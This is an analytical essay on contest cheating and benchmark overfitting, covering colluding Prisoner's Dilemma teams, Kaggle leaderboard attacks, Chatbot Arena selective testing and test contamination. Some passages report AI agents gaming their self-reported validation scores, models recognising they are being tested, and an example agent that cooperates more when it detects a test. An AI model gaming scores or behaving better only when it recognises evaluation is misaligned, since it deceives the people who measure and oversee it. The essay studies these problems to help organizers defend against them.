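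They also entered a disguised team under the name Constantin Ionescu, an invented student from Timisoara, Romania. They sent his e-mail from a free account and added typing errors to make it look authentic. The organizers apparently did not notice the deception, although they accepted only one copy of his helper.

In 2005 the organizers limited each person to 20 programs, and many more entrants used teams after seeing the tactic win. Godfather won the standard league of 192 strategies with the help of 20 Hitmen. The disguised team's leader came fifth, and again it apparently went undetected. According to Rogers and colleagues, leaders of different teams took three of the top four places.

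The noisy league had a different winner. According to Au (2006), *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Southampton's leader, now using the BCH code, won with an average of 433.8 points per match, ahead of another team's leader with 414.1. Godfather, which had no protection against errors, didn't reach the top 25. Because the two leagues had similar fields, this is good evidence that error correction made a difference and that Southampton's win was not only due to its number of entries.

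### Can an organizer detect collusion?

The 2005 competition also had a league that accepted only one strategy per team, to keep out colluding groups. It had 50 entries. Slany and Kienreich's improved Tit for Tat came second, 1.2% behind APavlov, a program by Jiawei Li. Because the margin was small, Slany and Kienreich closely examined the match records.

Two programs near the bottom of the table, both with lower scores than a program that moved at random, behaved suspiciously. After a particular series of moves, they kept cooperating with APavlov even though it defected every time. They didn't do this for the organizers' standard programs, but they seemed to do it for Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which the two men swear was not part of any team. Slany and Kienreich concluded that their suspicion was most likely mistaken. The two leading programs, APavlov and their own, both contained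 routines for recovering from mutual retaliation, and those routines probably happened to trigger the weak programs' cooperation.

Slany and Kienreich then proved that a simplified version of the detection problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. In their definition, two programs collude if, after a given number of moves, one defects for a given number of rounds while the other cooperates. For any computer program *M*, one can build a player that runs *M* and, only if *M* finishes, cooperates once and then defects once. Paired with a partner that always cooperates, this player produces the collusion pattern exactly when *M* finishes. A perfect collusion detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this.

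The proof shows that no tool can read the code of any two programs and always be right about them. It has little bearing on a real contest, because it depends on a player that may compute forever without making a move. An organizer who sets a time limit for each move can run the two programs against each other for 200 rounds and see what they do. One match is enough for programs without random moves, and repeated matches give a good estimate for the rest.

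Collusion is hard to identify from a pattern of moves because the same pattern can occur without an agreement. By Slany and Kienreich's definition, a program that always defects colludes with any program that always cooperates, even if the people who wrote them have never heard of each other. Slany and Kienreich accept that formal methods alone can't decide what counts as collusion.

Small favours are also hard to spot, and they can decide a close contest. Tit for Tat won Axelrod's second tournament by 0.85 points a match, or about 54 points over 63 matches. If a helper had let the runner-up exploit it throughout one 151-round match, the runner-up would have scored about 300 points more than from mutual cooperation, so even a partial, well-disguised favour could have changed the winner.

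Large favours are much easier to find. Au used the results of the 2005 noisy league to identify three teams. He also tested his own 20 entries by removing most of them from the calculation. The scores of most other programs fell, so his programs had been cooperating with the rest of the field. Removing the three teams' helpers instead raised the scores of programs outside the teams. An organizer can run this check without reading any code.

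### Did the teams break the contest or discover something?

Glynatsi and Knight quote a magazine article's complaint that the winning strategy "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", in which the prisoners can't communicate. CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, makes the better objection that Southampton's programs apparently scored less on average than the Tit for Tat strategy, so their method worked only because the contest rewarded the top individual score. Defecting against outsiders added little or nothing to the team's points and mainly lowered rivals' scores.

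One commenter on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), a blog post about the result, compared the helpers to martyrs and to soldiers who die for an empire. Another, Patri Friedman, replied that soldiers use up a society's resources, whereas the extra entries had used none.

*Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, argues that a program with the password would outscore an obedient helper if it defected against the leader and played Tit for Tat with everyone else. In an evolving population, such programs would replace the helpers, and the leaders would then lose their advantage. If the helpers are the leader's relatives, and so benefit from its success, the payoffs no longer form a prisoner's dilemma.

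The entrants had a strong answer to the charge of cheating, because the organizers had invited multiple entries and, according to Slany and Kienreich, the call for participation explicitly allowed cooperating strategies. The University of Southampton announced a solution that let agents "collude, rather than compete". Rogers and colleagues compare the method to kin selection in biology, in which animals make sacrifices for relatives they can recognize.

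Their experiments with noise also weaken the objection about averages. With four helpers in the field of 18, the team took the top five places and averaged 2.35 points a round. Tit for Tat had averaged 2.25 in the same field before the team joined. Because helpers recognize their teammates, they can ignore a teammate's accidental defection, which a stranger has to treat as a possible attack. This benefit doesn't depend on a prize for first place.

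Evidence that such teams could evolve is weaker. In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) accept that the original helpers would quickly die out. The group, which includes APavlov's author and Kendall, one of the organizers, designed programs that all start as leaders, each with a 70% chance per generation of permanently becoming a helper. Each program occupied one square of a 200 by 200 grid and played its eight neighbours, and the highest scorer in each neighbourhood took over the central square. Starting from 20% of the population, the new strategy displaced each of six familiar ones, including Tit for Tat.

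However, the rule for taking over squares is itself winner-take-all, and the researchers imposed the change of role. The six rivals did not include one that knew the password but refused to serve, so the simulation does not address the blog's main objection.

The teams followed the rules, and their use of error correction was an advance. But the 2004 ranking isn't evidence that Tit for Tat had been surpassed as a strategy for independent players, because the winner had chosen many of its own opponents. The format gave teams an incentive to collude. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) later deliberately gave learning agents such an incentive by awarding a tournament's winner everybody's payoffs.

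### What would have stopped them?

A limit on the number of entries has to be very low to work. In the 2005 noisy league, 29 of 36 participants entered one program, and four entered the maximum of 20. Three of those four ran teams, and the fourth was Au, whose DBS program came third behind the lead programs of two teams. He recalculated the scores after removing equal numbers of helpers from each team, and DBS came first once each team had lost nine. A limit of about 11 entries might therefore have changed the winner, if the entrants had otherwise played the same way.

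Even a few helpers can be too many, as a formula from Slany and Kienreich shows. Let *A* be the best honest program's average per round against ordinary opponents, and *B* the leader's. In a field of *n* programs, the leader wins if its number of helpers exceeds

*n* × (*A* − *B*) / (*T* − *B* − *P* + *A*).

With Axelrod's payoffs, and with *A* = 2.6 and *B* = 2.5, this is 2.4% of the field. Five helpers among 200 programs would therefore lift a slightly weaker leader into first place. If the leader is as good as its best rival, one helper is enough.

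One entry per team is a better rule because a team can no longer submit its own helpers. Each helper must then be entered by another person who is willing to lose, or under a false identity. The Ionescu entry shows that false identities are easy to use when organizers accept submissions by e-mail, so the rule needs identity checks. Identity checks wouldn't stop real people from agreeing to collude. Slany and Kienreich point out that one of them taught 750 students a year, any of whom he could in theory have recruited. The rule also can't stop copies of an entry from recognizing each other when the format puts several of them in the same game, as the Melting Pot contest did.

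Code inspection would have easily caught the openly submitted teams. Godfather's code, for example, has a variable that records whether the opponent has so far played like a Hitman. A careful cheat would use less obvious names and signals, but an organizer can also replay one program's opening moves to another and see whether the second suddenly becomes generous. Given the false alarm over APavlov, organizers should respond to a positive result by questioning the entrant, not by disqualifying them automatically.

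Organizers can also change the scoring so that a team doesn't benefit from sacrificing some of its programs to help another. If each entrant's score is the average score of all their programs, the team in the worked example falls from first place to last, and organizers don't have to prove collusion. However, this penalizes people who submit experimental variants in good faith, and it fails if a team registers its helpers under other names.

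Organizers could also remove the lowest-scoring programs from the opponent pool and recalculate everyone's average, much as unsuccessful programs died out in Axelrod's simulated generations. In the example, the leader then ties with the 40 honest programs at 24,600 points each. This works even when the organizer doesn't know who wrote the helpers, but it also discards honest programs that happened to do badly, and it would miss helpers that score well, as Southampton's did in the noisy tests. Ranking methods that ignore duplicate entries would reduce the influence of ten identical helpers to that of one, but one helper can still decide the winner in a close field.

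## How far do entrants overfit to a leaderboard?

Kaggle entrants don't play one another, so they can't win by entering helpers. But they can submit many times and learn from each score.

Kaggle publishes a training set with the answers and a test set without them. It randomly splits the test set into a public part, used for the running leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the prizes. It doesn't say which items belong to which part, so entrants have to submit predictions for all of them.

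Every public score reveals something about the public answers. If an entrant changes one answer in a yes/no contest and the public score rises, that item is public and the new answer is right. If the score falls, the old answer was right, and if it stays the same, the item is private. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, so this method is too slow for a large test set. But an entrant can also learn about all the items at once.

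### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Suppose an entrant knows nothing about a yes/no task. They fill in *k* answer sets at random, submit them all and note the public scores. When a set scores below 50%, they flip every answer in it so that it scores above 50%. For their final submission, they answer each item by majority vote across the resulting *k* sets.

With *n* public items, a random set lands above or below 50% by luck. After the flips, the average set is right on a share of the public items equal to 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*). For 2,000 items this is only 50.9%, but the majority vote adds up many small advantages. On any one public item, the correct votes exceed half of *k* by *k*/√(2π*n*) on average, with a standard deviation of √*k*/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the expected public score:

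Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With *n* = 2,000 and *k* = 500, the correct answer leads by about 4.5 votes, with a standard deviation of 11.2, and the public score is about 65%. The private score stays at 50%, because the public scores contained no information about the private items.

| Random submissions | 200 public items | 2,000 public items | 20,000 public items |
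|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| 500 | 90% | 65% | 55% |

This attack can't win a Kaggle prize, since the private part decides the ranking. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends the same safeguard of judging contestants only on items for which they never received a score. But the attack makes the public leaderboard useless as a guide, and an honest entrant who keeps any small change that raises the public score accidentally carries out a mild version of it.

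### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed to protect the public leaderboard by showing entrants less. The organizer chooses a margin, η, and follows these steps for each entrant:

1. Begin with no score on display.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the public items, but don't show it.
3. If it is the first submission, or if its error rate is lower than the displayed one by more than η, round the new rate to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
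4. Otherwise, leave the old figure in place.

The random attack gains little from this because, after a few lucky sets, hardly any new set beats the record by the margin, and the attacker keeps seeing the same number.

The proof relies on the same idea. An error rate can fall by η at most about 1/η times, so a short list of the improvements and when they occurred captures everything the entrant learned. Few such lists are possible, so there are few final entries the entrant could have arrived at, and a large enough public set gives a fair estimate for all of them at once. Blum and Hardt measure leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any time, between the displayed error rate and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, the Ladder very probably keeps this below a constant times

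(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the random attack grows like √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

The guarantee is weak at the size of a real contest. For 4,000 public items and 500 submissions, the formula with the best choice of margin guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the displayed rate is within about 22 percentage points of the true rate. The random attack moves an ordinary leaderboard of that size by 11 points. But the guaranteed error limit grows more slowly with the number of submissions than the attack's effect does. With 2,000 submissions, the attack moves the ordinary leaderboard by 21 points, while the limit rises by only about one point.

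The method performs much better in practice than the formula guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, accepting an improvement only if it exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new entry and the old best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 public items, the displayed score's error was no larger than chance would explain. They also reran a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle, since there had been little overfitting to remove. Scores on the private set of 8,400 items did not reliably separate the public leader from seven of the next nine entries.

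*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding randomness. A thousandfold increase in data now cuts the possible error by a factor of about 16 instead of 10.

Entrants can weaken the protection by using several accounts, because the organizer tracks each account's record separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Kaggle therefore needs identity checks for much the same reason the prisoner's dilemma tournaments did.

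### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

For several years, the best evidence on how much entrants overfit came from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), which compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle normally splits its test sets at random into public and private parts, so an entry that hasn't adapted to the public items should score about the same on both. A higher public score suggests overfitting.

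The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of these, public and private scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The largest had more than 35,000 submissions.

Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth separately. In two of the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed noticeably, but only by about one percentage point. In one of those two, the private scores were higher.

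Five of the 34 competitions had unusually large average gaps between public and private scores:

| Competition's test data | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | The split was not properly random |
| Brain recordings | About 4,000 items, but from only seven people |
| Public part of 90 items | Too small |
| Private part of 209 items | Too small |
| Private part of 100 items | Too small |

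They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. A finer statistical test found more large gaps than expected by chance, especially among top entries, so there was probably some overfitting. However, the test assumes that each submission had its own random split, and many submissions were closely related.

The study provides reassuring evidence about scores but less evidence about who won. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out changes in rank because luck alone can reorder entries that are almost tied. An organizer awarding a single prize still has to worry about that luck.

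### Do AI agents overfit more than people?

AI agents now do much of the work that Kaggle entrants used to do by hand, and they can try hundreds of ideas. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents built on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets. The agents received a validation score after each attempt, while the researchers kept a separate test set hidden. Validation and test scores stayed close together, even in runs of several hundred attempts.

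The agents didn't seem to need precise scores. They did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets when the researchers told them only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder. This supports Blum and Hardt's suggestion that people are in effect running the Ladder on themselves when they only ask whether a new entry clearly beats their old one.

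Another explanation, from Bertran and colleagues, is that good strategies are short. They had an agent summarize each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had never received a validation score. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can't contain the answers to thousands of validation items, so the gains must mostly have come from something general.

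The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of the 102 improvements recorded in that setup, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden result. New agents working from summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38.

*AIRA_2* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions for AI agents. Choosing each agent's final submission by its hidden test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals in those experiments by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain overstates the damage from overfitting, since choosing by test score also selects for good luck on the test. Some of the agents had also gamed their self-reported validation scores, which an organizer can prevent by computing the scores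 itself.

### Choosing the best of many private tries

Chatbot Arena has no fixed answers for entrants to learn. Visitors to the site type a question, see replies from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into ratings with a statistical model similar to Elo. By early 2025, the site had become the most influential ranking of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some companies were benefiting from repeated submissions despite the lack of fixed answers.

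Companies could test several versions of a model under code names and then make only one public, without revealing how the others had scored. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 such versions between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten. They found none from academic labs. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

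Two identical copies of one Cohere model were submitted to measure how much private testing helps. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other companies or labs in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the experiment had found only statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish only the higher-scoring copy benefits from that noise.

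Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the researchers chose how much the simulated versions differed in true quality, and that this choice determined the result. When Arena simulated identical versions using real voting data, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

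The experiment with identical copies fits Arena's figure fairly well. The margins of error of roughly 20 points imply a standard deviation of about 10, so the luckiest of 27 identical versions should score about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink this error, which falls with the square root of the number of votes. Luck alone can hardly produce a gain of 100 points, so most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between versions.

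Arena considers such gains harmless, since part of a benchmark's job is to help companies find their best model. This holds if the version voters like best is also best for other purposes, but Singh and colleagues have some evidence that it isn't always. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. Still, a company with 27 tries has a much better chance of matching voters' taste than a lab with one.

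The programmer Simon Willison criticized Arena's first public response for not addressing this incentive. Meta's case also shows how a leaderboard can rate something other than the product. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

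Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. Arena instead promised to state that anyone may test several versions. If a company has tested more than ten in parallel, Arena will also mark the chosen model's score as provisional until it has received 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes dilute the lucky ones but do not remove them. Computing the public score only from votes cast after the company chooses a model would remove this bias, as the private part of Kaggle's test set does. The company could still use private tests to learn what voters like.

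### Does the good news carry over to cooperation contests?

The Kaggle results come from contests with thousands of test items, while a cooperation contest may have a few dozen scenarios. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the effect of the number of test items when a language model repeatedly proposes new candidates and keeps the one that scores best. After 19 generations, the system's estimate of its improvement was too high by 10.8 percentage points when it chose candidates using 16 test items, 6.1 points with 64 items and 1.8 points with 256.

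Playing each scenario many times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an entrant has 20 versions of an agent that are equally good overall, but each suits some scenarios better than others. Each version's scenario scores vary around its true average with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the entrant keeps the version with the highest average over 30 scenarios, that average will be about 3.4 points too high. With 10,000 independent scenarios, it would be 0.2 points too high. Replays reduce the luck within each scenario, but the contest still has only 30 scenarios, much as the brain-recording competition had 4,000 items but only seven people.

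One-bit feedback can't guarantee much with so few scenarios either. In one example, Bertran and colleagues allow 50 attempts and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation items, their basic formula limits the gap between the validation score and the true score to 4.7 points. With 30 items, the same formula gives a limit of 61 points. An entrant would probably overfit far less than that, but the formula can't guarantee it.

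Organizers of cooperation contests may also be tempted to publish a separate score for each scenario. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can undo much of the Ladder's protection. An entry that sets no overall record may still be the best on some combination of tasks, which means that far more entries produce new feedback. In the worst case, the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of tasks is fixed, but with the square root once there are enough tasks.

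They demonstrated the danger on four language-model benchmarks with an attack much like the random answer sets. Each submission sent every question to one of two existing models at random, and the final entry combined the submissions that had scored well. In one condition, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. They counted how often the final entry came first on the test data used for feedback but not on fresh data.

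| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, many more than a contest would normally allow. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. As a precaution, the organizer of a contest with a single prize can easily show entrants their overall score and withhold the scenario scores until the end. Entrants then learn less about where their agents fail, which is a drawback if the contest is also supposed to advance research.

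Opponents that react to an entrant's moves also leak information. A Kaggle entrant gets one score per submission, but an agent in a game can observe how its partners behave. A few rounds may reveal that one of the organizers' background agents always forgives a first defection, and the entrant can exploit this in every scenario where that agent appears.

This also weakens the argument that short strategies don't overfit. Thirty-two tokens are too few to store the labels of thousands of photographs, but enough for an instruction to defect once against a forgiving partner. A fresh agent could reproduce that strategy from a summary, and the strategy could still fail as soon as the partners change.

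Melting Pot and Concordia both used hidden final scenarios, which catch some of this overfitting. Luck still affects the final ranking, though. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top score on a private test also tends to be too high, and recommends reporting how likely each entrant is to hold each rank and grouping entrants into tiers when the data can't separate them.

A lower score in the final is also hard to interpret if the organizers deliberately made the hidden partners more difficult. Roelofs and colleagues could attribute gaps to overfitting only because Kaggle's splits were mostly random. Organizers of a cooperation contest could get similar evidence by using two hidden sets, one drawn at random from the same pool as the practice scenarios and the other containing new partners. A drop on the first set would indicate overfitting to the practice scenarios, and a further drop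 on the second would come from the new partners.

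## How long does a secret test stay secret?

Hidden scenarios protect a contest only while entrants can't find out what is in them, and entrants have many chances to find out if the contest runs for several years. Repeated scoring slowly reveals information about the scenarios. Organizers also publish the winning programs, AI companies train their models on web pages that contain test questions, and practice examples show entrants what the hidden scenarios will look like.

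Organizers have four main ways to keep a test unseen across rounds:

| Method | What entrants can learn during a round | What they can learn before the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one private set for years | Their scores, and what the public examples have in common with the test | Which published programs did well on the tasks they will face again |
| Write a new private set each round | The same | The winners' programs and the organizers' habits |
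| Create the tasks after the entry deadline | The kind of task | The old test itself, which no longer counts |
| Generate tasks from a known family | Regularities in how the generator works | The same regularities, unless the organizer changes the generator |

### The K Prize

SWE-bench, a well-known test of AI programmers, has been public since 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task gives the AI a real report of a problem (an issue) and the software as it was before anyone fixed the problem. The AI writes a fix, and automatic tests that it can't see check whether the fix works. But the issues and the human fixes are on the public web, where AI companies collect training data.

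OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines leaks from a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that experts had checked. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Google's model did so given only the task's ID. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this test.

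Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, launched the K Prize to measure how AI programmers perform "when they can't cheat". He offered $1 million to the first open-source entry to solve more than 90% of the tasks. The first round drew 616 teams and closed on 12 March 2025. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski explained that his team began collecting the test only after the deadline and built it entirely from GitHub issues filed after that date. Nobody could leak the test or train a model on it before the deadline, because it didn't exist yet. Forecasting tournaments get the same protection by asking about future events.

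The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Konwinski was already planning the next phase when the first round closed. Entrants finished their programs in March 2025, so the 7.5% doesn't measure how well AI can program now.

### Contamination or small computers?

In about August 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9%, about 67 points above the K Prize winner's. Contamination, meaning that the models had already seen the public test, probably explains only a small part of that gap.

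*BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten entries. On SWE-bench Verified, no entry lost more than 11.8% of its score. A loss of that size would lower a score of 74.9% to about 66%.

Entries lost more of their score on harder tasks. All ten entries lost more than 20% of their score on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, and less than 10% on tasks rated at under an hour. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder test in several programming languages, the worst-affected entry lost 55.9%. Even a loss that large would only reduce the original score of 74.9% to 33%. The method can only remove contamination that it detects, but it would have to miss a great deal for contamination to explain the K Prize result.

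Computing limits are a more likely cause of much of the gap. K Prize entries had to run offline on Kaggle's hardware, with models anyone could download. The leading entries on SWE-bench could call the largest commercial models over the internet. The effect of these limits is hard to separate from the effect of secrecy, because an organizer who lets entries use a company's servers also has to let them send the test there.

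Task quality may also have differed. Konwinski's team adapted SWE-bench's method for collecting tasks. When OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks from the original collection, it kept only 500 for the Verified set. If the K Prize tasks were checked less thoroughly than the Verified ones, some may have been impossible to pass even with a correct fix.

An organizer could separate the effects of contamination and computing limits by running the same offline entries on old public issues and new ones. If the old and new issues were matched for difficulty, the difference in scores would estimate contamination. Running a large commercial model on the new issues would then show how much the computing limits lower scores.

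Contamination also distorts a ranking less when every entrant uses the same model. On Multi-SWE-bench, entries with the same model but different surrounding software differed by at most 3.3 percentage points in how much of their score they lost. The leaked knowledge is mostly in the model, so it helps everyone who uses that model about equally.

### Tests that organizers keep refreshing

Like the K Prize, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use new GitHub issues, but they add them regularly instead of setting a single deadline. This protects a comparison from contamination only if the issues are newer than the training data of every model compared. Models tested in different months also face different tasks, so one may score higher only because its tasks were easier.

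Fresh tasks can still resemble old ones. Badertdinov's group built software that automatically collects programming tasks from GitHub issues. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) released more than 32,000 of these tasks for training AI programmers, plus over 120,000 with less preparation. A model trained on them will probably do better on next month's issues, even if it has never seen the answers. That is a real gain if the goal is to fix GitHub issues. But if the contest is supposed to measure general programming ability, part of the gain may be overfitting, which testing on more new GitHub issues won't reveal.

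### The ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize is a contest built on puzzles that need little prior knowledge. In the original format, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The contest used one version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, from 2020 to 2024 and introduced a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

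The organizers divide the evaluation puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles through the companies' servers. Results on the private set decide the prizes, and those tests run only on Kaggle's machines, without internet access. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, results on the semi-private set also determine the standings during the contest.

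| Program | Test | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, from the 2020 contest | ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 39.0% |
| Icecuber | ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 17.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 (medium), May 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 53.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 (medium), May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 3.0% |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | ARC-AGI-2 | Private | 24.0% |
| Johan Land's program, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Public | 76.1% |
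| Johan Land's program, February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 72.9% |

Icecuber's public score comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests. Its semi-private score and o3's scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version. The drop from 39% to 17% could mean that Icecuber was fitted to the public puzzles, or that the hidden puzzles were harder.

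The small drop in Land's score is also hard to interpret. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) gives three likely reasons: somewhat worse performance on unseen puzzles, an unstable connection to OpenAI's service, and the loss of a feature that let the model call other software. OpenAI disables that feature when it promises not to store a customer's data, so a precaution that kept the puzzles secret also changed the program being tested. The drop could also be due to luck. With 120 puzzles in each set, chance alone would give the difference between the scores a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, and the observed difference is only 3.2 points.

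The ARC-AGI-2 results also give a rough idea of how much computing limits can matter. NVARC's 24.0%, listed in ARC Prize's 2025 results, cost $0.20 per puzzle. Land's program scored 49 points higher but cost $38.99 per puzzle, almost 200 times as much. The two programs also used different models and ran on different hidden sets, so spending does not explain the whole gap. Still, the best private score is a poor guide to what the best available system can do.

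### Overfitting that a private set can't detect

The organizers now believe that AI models have overfitted to both versions. Their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes a model that used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although it had received only grids of numbers and instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organizers conclude that ARC puzzles are well represented in the model's training data. They say they cannot determine whether the overfitting is accidental or intentional.

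The colours are strong evidence that the model was familiar with the test, but they don't show how many points this added to its score. If the private puzzles come from the same pool as the public ones, practice on thousands of similar puzzles helps with both, even if the model never sees the private answers. NVARC, for example, trained on artificial puzzles. A small gap between public and private scores, like Land's, is therefore no evidence against this kind of overfitting.

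A new set of puzzles exposes it better, but may at first be too hard to rank anyone. In May 2025, every system in the organizers' comparison scored 3.0% or less on ARC-AGI-2, and the organizers treat scores below 5% as mostly noise. Nine months later, Land's program solved nearly three quarters of the semi-private puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more thorough change, replacing fixed puzzles with small video games that an agent explores to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, but most of the new version's games are private. The public games only demonstrate the format, and the organizers deliberately left out some of what occurs in the private ones.

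This seems to have made the public games less useful for tuning an entry. In its announcement of the first mid-contest prizes, for work up to 30 June, ARC Prize (2026) reports that the third-placed entrant found the public games an unreliable guide to leaderboard scores. But entrants then have to rely more on the leaderboard, which brings back the problem of repeated scoring.

Published solutions also spread quickly. The organizers gave these prizes to open-source entries and encouraged newcomers to copy one and improve it. The second and third entries already shared a template and a language model. Copying speeds up research, but in a cooperation contest it would also change the pool of opponents, much as Axelrod's report on his first tournament changed the pool for his second.

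### A data leak on Kaggle

In 2021 Breakthrough Listen, a project that searches for signs of extraterrestrial technology, held a Kaggle contest to find faint radio signals. The telescope makes six recordings, alternating between pointing at a star and pointing away from it. A signal from the star should appear only in the three recordings made while the telescope points at it, while interference from Earth can appear in all six. Because there are no known alien signals, the organizers inserted simulated ones into real recordings.

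More than 750 teams took part in the contest. *The Robots are Coming* (Croft, 2026) recounts that the organizers had to reset it partway through after finding that the test set was leaking information. They withdrew the data and issued a new release, which researchers still use, for example in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026).

The reset did not make the test a good substitute for real signals. Croft, who works on the project, says the winning entry in the relaunched contest exploited subtleties in how the organizers had inserted the artificial signals. Kaggle's split into public and private parts does not protect against this, because the software that made the signals leaves the same traces in both parts.

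A cooperation contest could have the same weakness if its organizers generate partners from a template. Suppose the template makes every selfish partner open with a compliment. An agent that learns to distrust compliments would do well on thousands of newly generated scenarios and badly with real people. Organizers can test for this by having another team write some of the partners without the template.

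### When a model recognises the test

Even a scenario that nobody has seen before can look like a test. OpenAI quotes GPT-5.2's reasoning on one SWE-bench task, in which the model recalled a detail from a later version of the software and then inferred that an automatic grader would check its fix ("Hidden tests will check new behavior"). The model that supplied ARC's colours without being told about them also recognised a type of test from its format alone.

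Neither case involved cooperation, where recognizing the test could do more harm. An agent that knows it is in a cooperation test can simply behave better than usual, whereas a programmer who knows about a hidden test still has to write code that passes it.

Suppose agent A cooperates 70% of the time in any situation. Agent B cooperates 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% otherwise. If *q* is the share of scenarios that B recognises, its score is

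90*q* + 50(1 − *q*).

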